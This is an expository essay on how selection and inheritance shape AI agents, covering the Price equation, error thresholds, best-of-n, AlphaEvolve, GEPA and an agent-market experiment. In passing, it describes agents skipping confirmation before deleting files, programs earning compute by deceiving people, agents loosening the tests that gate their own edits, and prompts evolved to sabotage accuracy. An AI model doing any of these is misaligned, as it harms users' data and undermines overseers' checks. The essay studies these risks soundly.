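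The slope doesn't show this because it measures only the line's steepness, and here the whole line is too low. For a parent at the average of 20%, the line predicts copies at 16.7%. This could happen if a model rewrites each prompt for the new agent and tends to put the confirmation step back in. In this example, the rewriting exactly offsets selection, so skipping would become rarer if the company stopped favouring fast agents.

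The other counterexample has no such tendency across the population. Copying fails only for the most successful agent.

| Agents | Skip rate | Copies of each | Skip rate of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 4 and 5 | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| 6 | 30% | 7 | 30% for four copies, 10% for three |

The parents average 20% and the slope is 0.86, so the breeder's equation predicts a rise of 4.3 points, but the twelve copies still average 20%. Agents 4 and 5 might skip confirmation because of a line in their system prompts, which is copied exactly, whereas agent 6 does so because of a long memory file that does not always fit into a new agent's context. The other five agents pass on their habits perfectly, but most of the next generation comes from agent 6.

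Godfrey-Smith considers it reasonable to respond by weighting each parent by its number of copies when measuring heritability. But heritability then depends on which parents succeed, so it is no longer a separate ingredient. In this example, the weighting lowers the slope to 0.67 and the predicted rise to 3.3 points, which is still too high because the copies of agent 6 err in only one direction.

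The philosopher Samir Okasha traces such failures to a general fact about correlations, which is that two of them can hold without a third. Parents with a trait can tend to have more offspring, and can also tend to have offspring with the trait, even if parents with more offspring don't tend to have offspring with the trait. Okasha therefore proposes directly requiring a correlation between how many offspring parents have and whether those offspring have the trait.

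Godfrey-Smith objects that Okasha's condition ignores the parents' own behaviour. Suppose all the agents skip confirmation equally often, and the company copies the polite ones more because of their tone. If those copies happen to skip confirmation more often, the condition holds even though nobody has selected for skipping. Godfrey-Smith instead keeps the usual conditions and adds that inheritance must have no directional bias.

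Selection can also oppose change by favouring intermediate values of a trait. A company might prefer agents that ask for confirmation neither too rarely nor too often. If some copies of these moderate agents ask more often than their parents and others less often, each generation can look exactly like the last, even with a heritability of 1. The selection term is zero in this case, because agents that ask more often are no more successful on average than those that ask less often.

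### How faithful copying must be

Many traits, such as an instruction in a prompt, are either present or absent. Copying fidelity is the probability that a copy keeps such a trait. If agents without the trait never acquire it, fidelity is also the slope of the regression of offspring on parents. But every copying error then removes the trait, so inheritance is biased and a positive slope does not guarantee that the trait will spread.

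Suppose 20% of agents have the habit of skipping confirmation, and the company copies them 1.5 times as often as the rest. Their copies then make up 27.3% of the next generation. If 60% of those copies keep the habit, its share falls to 16.4%. The breeder's equation with a heritability of 0.6 would predict a rise to 24.4%.

The chemist Manfred Eigen studied this limit in 1971, in a model of long molecules that copy themselves with errors. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, reduce it to two types. Each type has a replacement rate, which is its number of offspring multiplied by the fraction of them that carry no error. The fitter type persists only as long as its replacement rate is higher than its rival's. If the rival always copies correctly, the condition is

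fidelity × relative copying rate > 1

A variant that people copy 1.5 times as often as its rival needs a fidelity above two thirds to persist. This limit, called the error threshold, is lower if some of the rival's copies also fail. If a fifth of them are useless, a fidelity of just over 53% is enough.

The variant doesn't vanish suddenly as fidelity approaches the threshold. For a variant with a copying advantage of 1.5, a rival that copies perfectly, and failed copies that turn into the rival, the variant's share settles at these levels:

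| Fidelity | Fidelity × 1.5 | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 100% |
| 90% | 1.35 | 70% |
| 80% | 1.20 | 40% |
| 70% | 1.05 | 10% |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0% |

Eigen described the threshold as a limit on how much information a molecule can store. Prompts have a similar limit if their success depends on many details. If each instruction has a 99% chance of surviving a rewrite and all of them are necessary, a prompt with 40 instructions survives intact 66.9% of the time. That is just enough for a copying advantage of 1.5 to maintain the prompt, but a prompt with 41 instructions would fall below the threshold.

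The variant that is copied most can also lose to one that better survives rewriting. A finely tuned prompt that people copy three times as often as an ordinary one, but that survives only 30% of rewrites, has a replacement rate of 0.9. A plainer prompt that is copied 1.2 times as often as an ordinary one and survives 90% of rewrites has a rate of 1.08, so it outcompetes the first. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because a population can persist better on a low, broad fitness peak than on a tall, narrow one.

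Bull and colleagues add that the threshold is no longer strict if the rival can turn back into the fitter type. This is likely among agents on the same weights, since a habit that one agent shows may also arise in others without inheritance. If 5% of the copies of careful agents start skipping confirmation on their own, a variant that skips it, with 60% fidelity and a copying advantage of 1.5, settles at 20% of the population rather than zero. Without selection, it would settle at 11%.

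In a company with only twenty agents, a variant above the threshold can also disappear by chance. More agents reduce that risk but do little for a variant below the threshold, because the threshold exists even in an infinite population, as *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* explains. The article adds that the threshold depends on how fitness varies between types, but that most research assumes a single best type with all the others equally poor.

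Without selection, losses compound when each agent copies the one before it. A trait with a 90% chance of surviving each copying has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten in a row. If the chance per copying is 99%, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90%. If the company instead makes all ten copies from one stored original, each copy in the first example has a 90% chance of keeping the trait.

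Software can pass on a trait more faithfully than molecules can, because a computer can copy a file almost perfectly. Most losses occur when a model rewrites or summarises the file, or when a new model responds differently to the same text. The company can also test the copies and discard those that have lost the trait, which is a further round of selection.

### Programs that design their successors

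Copying matters less if each AI designs a new system instead of duplicating itself. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris models this case and asks whether selection would still improve the population.

With exact copying, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. Harris proves this result, which is a version of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. If half the programs have a fitness of 1 and half have a fitness of 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next average is 2.5. With inexact copying, the Price equation's transmission term can cancel this gain. Biologists usually treat mutations as small and roughly reversible, but an AI might design a successor that has little in common with itself.

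Harris arranges all possible programs in an infinite tree. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing various successors, and no line returns to an earlier program. Fitness is the amount of computing power that people give to a program's descendants. People control fitness but not which successors a program designs.

In Harris's model, a trait is heritable only if every successor that a program with the trait could produce also has it. This is far stricter than requiring a positive slope. A habit that is passed on in 99 out of 100 copyings is highly heritable by the breeder's measure but not heritable by Harris's. Harris's main example of a heritable trait is descent from a particular program, which no descendant can lose.

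Harris compares lines of descent by their lineage exponent, the factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run. The exponent is a geometric mean, so bad generations lower it more than they would lower an ordinary average. A lineage that alternates between multiplying by 1 and by 4 has an ordinary average of 2.5 but an exponent of 2, because it grows fourfold every two generations. A lineage that always multiplies by 2.2 outgrows it, and after twenty generations from an equal start makes up about 87% of the two combined.

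A descendant's exponent can never be higher than that of the program it came from, because the program's lineage includes the descendant's and so grows at least as fast in the long run. If every program has a definite exponent, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, even if it grows quickly for a while.

None of this guarantees that fitness rises. If each program can design only one successor, and that successor is half as fit as its designer, fitness falls towards zero. Selection cannot prevent this because there is never more than one kind of program to choose from. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI to design worse successors, but notes that a temporary decline might be a necessary step towards later success.

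A partial remedy is to require that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Harris calls this η-preservation. It ensures that the long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least η times the best reachable fitness. For example, if η is 0.1 and the best reachable fitness is 10, the long-run geometric mean is at least 1. Average fitness can still rise and fall forever, because a successor that matches its parent may have mostly poor successors.

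The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. If fitness has an upper limit, Harris proves that average fitness then converges to the best reachable value and that almost all programs end up with fitness close to it.

The proof compares growth rates. Let η be 0.1 and the best reachable fitness 10. A locked line close to the best fitness multiplies by almost 10 every generation. The unlocked programs multiply by at most 9, because at least a tenth of their successors are locked copies. Over fifty generations, a line that multiplies by 10 grows about 194 times as much as one that multiplies by 9. Locked lines with lower fitness fall behind in the same way. A much smaller η would also suffice, but convergence could take far longer.

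A drawback of this result is that the share of locked copies tends to 100%, and locked copies design nothing new. Reaching the highest possible fitness may also be bad for people, for example if programs earn computing power by deceiving them.

The guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program can then be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its successors outnumber all the locked copies. If most of those successors are unfit, most of the population is too, until the next breakthrough, when the same thing can happen again. Average fitness keeps reaching higher peaks, but a minority of extremely fit programs can account for nearly all of it.

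Harris leaves out communication between AIs, coalitions, and any adjustment of AI designs in response to people or other AIs. The tree also excludes merging codebases or reusing part of an earlier system, which makes the model a weaker fit for today's agents because engineers routinely combine one agent's prompt with another's tools. An exact duplicate of a prompt file on a fixed model is close to a locked copy until someone edits it. Harris lists as an open question how much of the convergence result would still hold if programs inherited only part of what made their ancestors successful.

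## Selecting single outputs

Every program in Harris's model designs a successor, but a chatbot's answer usually has no successor. Choosing among such answers, for example by picking the best of twenty draft letters, can greatly change what people receive without changing what the model does next.

### Best-of-n, voting and regenerating

In best-of-n, a model writes n answers to one request and a selector, often a second model that scores them, picks the best. In majority voting, the model works through the same problem several times and software returns the most common final answer, so no scores are needed. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends voting where scoring is expensive or unreliable. In many chat products, users can also select an answer by pressing a "regenerate" button until they get a satisfactory one.

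All three are one-off selection if the chosen output doesn't affect later outputs. An engineer can check this by making the selector pick different winners in two otherwise identical runs. If later outputs are the same on average in both runs, the selection was one-off.

Suppose a model deletes files without asking for confirmation in 5% of its outputs, and the selector always prefers an output that skips this step. The chosen output will ask for confirmation only if all n outputs do. If the outputs are independent, the probability of that is 0.95ⁿ, so

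share of chosen outputs that skip confirmation = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

With n = 16, the share is 1 − 0.44, or about 56%.

| Outputs per request (n) | Chosen outputs that skip | Next output without the selector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 5% |
| 16 | 56% | 5% |
| 64 | 96% | 5% |

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the model alone. For a habit that appears in 5% of the model's outputs, the limit with n = 16 is 80%. The selector in the example reaches only 56% because some batches contain two or more outputs that skip confirmation, and it can select only one of them.

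A user who presses "regenerate" until the model skips confirmation will need 20 attempts on average. The next conversation still starts at 5%.

Majority voting, by contrast, makes a rare habit rarer in the selected outputs. At least nine of the sixteen outputs would have to skip confirmation for skipping to win, which has a probability of about one in 60 million. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, with enough votes, the more probable of two competing answers almost always wins. Voting would therefore remove the habit almost entirely from what users see. As with one-off selection for the habit, the effect would be temporary, because the model would still skip confirmation in 5% of its outputs.

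### The cancellation in the Price equation

The Price equation splits a change in an average trait into a selection term and a transmission term. We can apply it here by treating the sixteen outputs as parents and the next unselected output as the offspring of the chosen one. The next output doesn't descend from the chosen one, but Gardner's derivation allows offspring to differ from their parents by any amount.

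Let z be 100% for an output that skips confirmation and 0% for one that asks. The chosen output has a relative fitness w of 16, and the other fifteen have a fitness of 0. Averaged over many batches, the terms are:

selection term = 56% − 5% = +51 points

transmission term = 5% − 56% = −51 points

The total change is zero, and would be with any other numbers. If the model skips confirmation at rate p and the chosen outputs skip it at rate s, the two terms are s − p and p − s.

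In a single batch, the sum may not be exactly zero. If one of the sixteen outputs skips confirmation, the batch average is 6.25%, so the terms are +93.75 and −95 points, and the sum is −1.25 points. This sum is the model's usual rate minus the batch average, so it would be the same whichever output the selector picked.

Frank gives another way to divide the same total:

change = Cov(w, z′) + average of Δz

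Here z′ is the offspring's trait, and the second average gives every parent equal weight. The next output has a 5% chance of skipping confirmation whichever output the selector picks, so the covariance is zero. The second term is also zero because the parents' average rate is 5% too, so this version has no opposing effects to cancel. Okasha strongly prefers this version because it keeps all effects of fitness out of the second term, whereas Frank sees advantages and drawbacks in both. The standard version is more useful for a company that wants to know what its customers received, because the selection term in that version records the 51-point difference between the chosen outputs and the model's usual ones.

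### A selector on every request

A company can also run the selector on every request. Its service will then skip confirmation in 56% of cases year after year, although no output inherits anything from another. This seems to contradict the claim that selection has a lasting effect only if something carries the selected difference forward.

The service, a model plus a selector, does have a disposition to skip confirmation. A customer can lose a file even though the model alone would usually have asked first. A safety test of the model without its selector would measure a skip rate of 5%, about one eleventh of the service's rate in use.

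However, the selector's past choices do not cause this disposition. Suppose the selector breaks on Monday and picks outputs at random, so that only 5% of them skip confirmation. Once it works again on Tuesday, the rate is 56%, the same as if it had never broken. If the company had instead been copying its winning agents, a day of random choices would have changed which agents it had on Tuesday. The best-of-n service shows retention rather than heredity, because the selector itself is what lasts, and it had the same preference before it made its first choice.

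The effect of a standing selector therefore doesn't accumulate. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a limit on how far best-of-n can move a model's outputs from their original distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most log n − 1 + 1/n. For n = 16 this is about 1.84, and the confirmation example reaches about 1.01. The limit depends on the number of outputs per request but not the number of requests, so it is the same after a million requests as after one. If the model's own rate instead rose to that of the chosen outputs after each round, the second round would start at 56% and the selector would raise it to more than 99.99%.

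The disposition also ends with the selector, so if the company switches the selector off to save the cost of fifteen extra outputs, the rate returns to 5% on the next request. An inherited habit would remain until the company changed whatever carried it.

From the service's replies alone, a user can't tell which kind of disposition it has. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, demonstrates a similar problem with simulated songs. Each generation has 1,000 singers, and each new singer learns from five singers of the previous generation. Over 20 generations, songs become simpler in almost the same way under three different conditions:

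- learners prefer teachers with simpler songs and copy them without bias;
- learners choose teachers at random but tend to simplify what they hear;
- learners prefer teachers with more complex songs but simplify them by more than enough to offset that preference.

The trend alone doesn't show whether selection caused it, or even which direction selection favoured. With an AI service, an engineer can turn off the selector and repeat the same requests. If the rate falls from 56% to 5%, the selector accounts for the difference.

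### Searches that build on earlier candidates

Some systems choose the best of many outputs and use them to produce more. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, did this with short computer programs for mathematical problems. It prompted a language model to write new versions of earlier programs, ran them, and used the better ones in later prompts. It typically developed a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of samples from the model.

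Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a more capable successor that can develop hundreds of lines of code with only thousands of samples. Its main loop has five steps:

1. The software takes a parent program and several other earlier programs from a database.
2. It puts them into a prompt, along with their scores, and a language model proposes edits to the parent.
3. The software applies the edits to create a child program.
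4. An evaluator runs the child and scores it.
5. The child and its score go into the database, where it may become a parent.

The child inherits every line that the edits don't change. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes another operation, crossover, in which the model combines ideas from two or more parents. In some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical searches, each new program also received the best solution from earlier programs and tried to improve it. Early programs could make large gains from a poor starting point, while later ones specialised in small refinements.

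Heredity lets improvements accumulate. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had been the best known for 56 years. It took 15 successive mutations to develop the search program that produced such results. To test heredity's contribution, Novikov and colleagues also ran a version that gave the model the same initial program every time. It performed worse than the full system on both problems they tried.

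*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models best-of-n with inheritance mathematically. In each generation, an agent creates n variants of its behaviour, an evaluator picks the one closest to the best possible behaviour, and the next generation starts from that variant. If a single variant can close at most half of the remaining gap between the agent's behaviour and the best possible behaviour, one generation leaves at least half of the gap, even with a million variants. Ten generations can reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size.

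Lo and Zhao also let the winner learn before the next round. In their simulations, learning closes a further 10% of the gap in each generation. An agent that creates one variant per generation needs 6.2 generations on average to eliminate 99% of its initial loss, while an agent that creates ten needs 3.9. They place OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes problem in the same framework, because its roughly 10,000 agents shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones.

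Heredity does not always help this much. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method and problem. Choosing the best of many independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method showed the model a random set of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring those with high scores. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. This suggests that much of the benefit can come from giving the model earlier programs to build on, even with little selection among them. But the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so chance may have decided some of the comparisons.

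Inheritance also costs money, because the prompt has to include the parent program and often other earlier ones. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that a new program took about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in an evolutionary search as in independent sampling. They compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, giving each method the same number of tokens. Evolution won by more than 5% in only 3 of the 15 comparisons.

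In the other three, evolution beat independent sampling by 23% to 28%. All three involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues attribute the larger advantage to a long path of possible improvements, along which editing a good program keeps producing better ones. Their margins are probably too low, since evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, whereas independent sampling had levelled off.

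A search can also improve a single solution by keeping each successful change, as the engineer did with a prompt. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proposes repeatedly sampling edits to the best solution so far, and reports that this simpler method is competitive with the more elaborate evolutionary systems.

### What remains after the search

An AlphaEvolve search does not change the language model that writes the candidate programs. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, consider this a limitation, because the model cannot learn the strategies that worked. Heredity occurs only among the programs, so if an operator deletes the database that stores them and starts again, the new search has no advantage over the first.

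Wang and colleagues built a system that can also train the model during the search, rewarding it for programs with high scores. In new searches without further training, the trained model improved its programs faster than the original model and reached better final scores, both on the problem it had trained on and on others. Training had turned part of the search's success into a lasting property of the model. Novikov and colleagues call training the next generation of base models on AlphaEvolve's gains a "natural next step".

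The winning program can also have lasting effects if someone uses it. Google adopted one of AlphaEvolve's programs, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, throughout its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. But using the rule does not change how AlphaEvolve approaches its next problem.

AlphaEvolve can also develop the instructions in its own prompts, which it stores in a separate database. If engineers keep the new instructions after a search, part of the agent has changed, even though the weights have not. If they delete them, the next search starts with the original instructions.

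### How a choice stops being one-off

A chosen answer can affect later outputs without anyone planning a search. This happens in several ordinary ways:

| What happens to the chosen output | What it can affect | What ends its direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in the conversation | Later turns | The conversation ends, or a summary omits it |
| An agent saves it to a file | Sessions that read the file | Someone deletes or rewrites the file |
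| A team adds it to a prompt as an example | Every session with that prompt | Someone removes the example |
| A developer trains a model on it | Every output of the trained model | The developer replaces the weights |

A user who presses "regenerate" and accepts the fourth answer will often continue the conversation, and the model then reads that answer before writing the next one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how earlier outputs affect later ones by inserting errors into a model's record of its previous turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Larger models had the same problem.

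*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that this effect disappeared when models used a thinking mode, in which they reason before they answer. It also cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

Even a modest effect of this kind can make repeated selection cumulative. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of skipping confirmation on a given turn, rising to 20% if the previous output skipped it, and that earlier turns have no effect. If the company uses best-of-16 on every turn, the chosen output skips confirmation in 56% of conversations on the first turn, 79% on the second and 89% on the third. The share levels off at about 95%. In a new conversation, the model's own rate returns to 5% and the rate among chosen outputs starts again at 56%.

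A saved output can have an effect even if no model reads it again. An agent might write sixteen versions of a clean-up script and keep one that deletes files without asking. If a company runs that script every night, the script will delete files without asking each time, whatever the agent does in its next session. If a later agent reads the script and writes another that also deletes files without asking, the new script has inherited the behavior.

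## Selecting prompts and scaffolds that are copied

A clean-up script passes on a habit only if a later agent reads and imitates it. A system prompt passes on habits more reliably, because the scaffold loads it into every session and a company can copy it to each new agent. Scaffold code works the same way. Researchers can also vary, copy and select prompts and scaffold code without changing the model, which makes them the easiest inheritance channels to experiment on.

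### Reproduction with outside help

A prompt file cannot copy itself, so it is what Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, calls a "scaffolded reproducer", something that reproduces only with the help of machinery outside itself. A virus is another, because it has to enter a cell and induce it to copy the virus's genetic material and make new protein coats. Genes are too, since cells copy DNA. A cell is a simple reproducer because its copying machinery is internal, and an animal is a collective reproducer because it consists of many cells that can themselves reproduce. An agent's scaffold code is also a scaffolded reproducer, although the two uses of "scaffold" have different origins.

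A prompt is copied by outside machinery, which may be a file system, an engineer or a language model. Prompts can still evolve despite this dependence, since Godfrey-Smith applies the same three Darwinian conditions to genes, organisms, artefacts and ideas.

A parent prompt contributes no physical material to its offspring. The philosopher James Griesemer holds that reproduction requires such a contribution. Godfrey-Smith disagrees in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), because retroviruses such as HIV clearly evolve without it. The infected cell builds each new virus from its own materials, and the parent virus determines only the form. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction. Prions, which are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way, are a more doubtful case of reproduction, because a prion reshapes a protein that already exists.

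Both cases have counterparts among agents. A company that launches a new agent with a copied prompt creates an offspring, as an infected cell does. If it instead pastes one instruction into an existing agent's prompt, it changes that agent, as a prion reshapes a protein. Either way, the instruction is copied, so counting its copies may predict behaviour better than counting new agents.

Most variation in prompts comes from edits and rewrites. A generation is one step from an existing version to a new one, however long that takes. An automated search can go through many generations in a day, while a prompt that is used for a year without anyone copying it produces none.

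Agents can inherit the standard used to select them. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs*, describe a deployed system as a model's weights plus a persistent state that contains tools, knowledge and tests. They propose that a separate agent edit this state, and that each edit take effect only if it passes a check, such as a regression test or human review. But because the tests are part of the state, they can be edited too, and an edit that loosened a test would make it easier for later edits of the same kind to pass.

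### From prompt search to scaffold search

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) traces the automated version of this process to work by Lehman and colleagues, who used a language model to produce variants of programs in an evolutionary search. Promptbreeder (2023) and EvoPrompt (2024) used evolutionary algorithms to find prompts that perform well on a given kind of task.

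Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, added a written diagnosis of each prompt's failures. Their system, GEPA, starts with a simple prompt and repeats this cycle:

1. The software finds the prompts that score highest on at least one validation task and removes any that another prompt outperforms overall. It draws a parent at random from the rest, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks.
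2. It runs the parent on a small batch of training tasks and records the model's reasoning, tool calls and scores, along with feedback such as error messages.
3. A language model reads the record and rewrites the prompt.
4. The software runs the new prompt on the same batch.
5. If the new prompt scores higher than its parent, it joins the pool, and the software records which prompt it came from. Otherwise the software discards it.
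6. The software scores the new member on all the validation tasks before the next cycle.

The parent prompt stays in the pool, so it can have more offspring. In a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice, the prompt for the second search began as a one-line request for a query. Its evolved descendant was about a page long, with instructions to look for connected documents that the first search had missed and to avoid merely rephrasing the question.

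Selecting parents too narrowly made the search worse. On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score by 12.44 points, while a version that always used the best prompt as the parent raised it by 6.05 points. That version tended to keep rewriting one early success without improving it.

Agrawal and colleagues also moved evolved prompts to another model, which is the transplant test for whether a file carries a trait. Prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini raised that model's average score from 53.03% to 65.22%. Prompts evolved on Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.03%, about three quarters of that gain. The transferred prompts added almost 28 points on one task and about one point on another.

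The same procedure can select for prompts that make a model fail. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the scoring, GEPA found an instruction that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. The prompts had to keep all the information needed for the task, but the search could add distractions such as trivia.

Other systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), extend the search to an agent's code. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) searches over scaffolds, which are Python programs that control what the model sees and remembers during a task. The programming agent Claude Code writes the new versions, and a typical run evaluates about 60 of them over 20 rounds. One scaffold found this way for mathematics problems raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points on five models that were not used in the search.

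Parentage is less clear in Meta-Harness than in GEPA because Claude Code can read the code, scores and detailed logs of any earlier scaffold. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round and referred to more than 20 earlier scaffolds. It often started from a strong scaffold, although no rule required this. It could also learn what to avoid from a failed scaffold, which then influenced the next version without passing on its traits.

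In a text-classification test, the best scaffold reached 56.7% accuracy when Claude Code could read these logs, and 41.3% when it had only the earlier code and scores. Much of the improvement therefore came from better-informed rewriting.

### A market for arithmetic

In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, neither the agents nor the model that rewrites their prompts is told what selection favours. Each run starts with 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking turned off. Their system prompts are different rewrites of the same short prompt for an arithmetic service. In each of 25 rounds, every agent receives the same problem, which is to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

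Agents begin with 1,000 units of currency and earn 100 for submitting any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500 units and tokens are free. In the token market, each output token costs one unit and wrong answers carry no penalty.

An agent goes bankrupt and leaves when its balance falls below zero. To replace it, the software picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites that agent's prompt "with variation". Agents receive no feedback, have no memory and are not told the payment rules or that they can go bankrupt. They therefore cannot adjust their behaviour to the market or act strategically to survive.

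A neutral condition has no payments or bankruptcy. In each round, the software removes two agents at random and replaces them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each of the three conditions ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left at the end | Largest lineage's share of agents |
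|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The changes are visible in the late prompts, which included "Double-check your calculations" in the accuracy market, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" in the token market.

Accuracy fell in the token market, even though the market did not reward wrong answers, because Claude calculates more accurately when it writes out its working, which takes tokens. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across 1,751 agents and between 0.78 and 0.82 within each condition, including the neutral one, so selection did not create it. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other.

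An engineer could delete the formal greeting that spread with the order look-up instruction, but could not delete a correlated trait like this one. The connection between tokens and accuracy comes from how the model calculates, so separating them may require a different model or a calculator tool. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model and chose arithmetic because they expected this connection. Other correlated traits may be harder to anticipate.

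The correlation also doesn't determine how far the second trait moves. Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market as agents used 131 more tokens, but fell by only 27 points in the token market as they used 149 fewer. One reason is that accuracy started at 37%, so it had much less room to fall than to rise.

Most real AI services also pay for tokens or limit them. Customers who check answers would stop using an agent that was cheap but wrong, so Pilgrim and colleagues think the danger is greater in work that nobody checks.

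### What the neutral condition measures

The neutral condition removes differential success but keeps heredity, because each new prompt is a rewrite of an existing agent's prompt. Its results therefore reflect both variation bias and chance. Accuracy rose by 29 points and token use by 73, which suggests that the rewriting model tends to make prompts more elaborate.

Neither rise was statistically significant after correction for the study's 12 tests. For accuracy, the p-value (the probability of a change at least this large if there were no real trend) was 0.039 before the correction and 0.117 after. But Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs are too few to rule out a bias. A bias of 29 points would be large if it were real.

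Comparing the markets with the neutral condition estimates the effect of selection better than comparing the first round with the last. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, by 27 points, and significantly lower in the token market, by 57 points. Token use in the accuracy market was not significantly higher than in the neutral condition, so rewriting alone may explain the increase over the rounds.

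Even these differences are imperfect estimates. The neutral condition replaced two agents per round, while the accuracy market replaced 0.74 on average, so bias had more chances to build up in the neutral condition. The bias may also depend on the prompt. A model that elaborates on a plain prompt might instead make a "silent calculator" prompt stricter.

No condition keeps selection while removing heredity, so the neutral condition cannot show how much of the change required heredity. An agent in the accuracy market breaks even at 80% accuracy, so a more accurate one can stay for the whole run. The market replaced about 18 or 19 agents per run, fewer than the 20 it started with. Some of the rise in accuracy could therefore come from accurate agents staying in the market rather than from heredity.

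Suppose 37% of rewrites of the original prompt produce agents that are always right, and the other 63% produce agents that are always wrong. An agent that is always wrong loses 400 units per round and goes bankrupt after three rounds. If every replacement is a fresh rewrite of the original prompt, nothing passes from successful agents to new ones. By round 25, though, each of the 20 places has had up to nine chances to get one that is always right. The probability that all nine were wrong is 0.63⁹, or about 1.6%, so average accuracy would be about 98%.

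This version shows that accuracy could rise to 94% without inheritance. However, it would need about 33 replacements per run instead of 18 or 19, and real agents are less extreme.

A further control could settle the matter. It would keep the payments and bankruptcies, but every replacement would descend directly from the original prompt, and every agent would have to leave after a fixed number of rounds. With a limit of five rounds in the example above, agents that are always right stay for five rounds and the others for three. Accuracy without inheritance then levels off at about 49%:

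(0.37 × 5) ÷ (0.37 × 5 + 0.63 × 3) ≈ 0.49

The researchers would compare this control with a market that has the same time limit but copies successful agents. If accuracy still reached 94% there, retention could not explain the difference.

| Design | Who leaves | Source of new prompts | What can change average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy market | Bankrupt agents | Successful agents | Inheritance, retention, variation bias |
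| Neutral condition | Random agents | Random agents | Variation bias, chance |
| Missing control | Bankrupt agents, and all others after five rounds | Original prompt | Brief retention, variation bias |
| Market with a time limit | Bankrupt agents, and all others after five rounds | Successful agents | Inheritance, brief retention, variation bias |

The control also has to match the amount of rewriting. A prompt in the fifth generation has been rewritten five times, so variation bias has had more chances to affect it than in a single rewrite of the original. Each replacement in the control should therefore go through the same number of successive rewrites as its counterpart, with no selection between rewrites.

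The lineages already provide some evidence. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition, where turnover was almost the same, so some agents' prompts did spread at the expense of others. Retention is also a weaker explanation in the token market, because the software made about 50 replacements per run.

However, shared ancestry doesn't show how closely new agents resembled their parents, and none of the 12 tests compares parents with their offspring. Pilgrim and colleagues published their prompts and transcripts, so other researchers could calculate heritability from them. The neutral condition would be especially useful for this because its parents were chosen at random.

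### Agents that write their own strategies

Agents can also inherit strategies while knowing what they are competing for. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one player, the donor, gives up some resources and another receives twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its resources while others give. Donors can see how generous the recipient was in the previous round, and how that recipient's partner had behaved before that.

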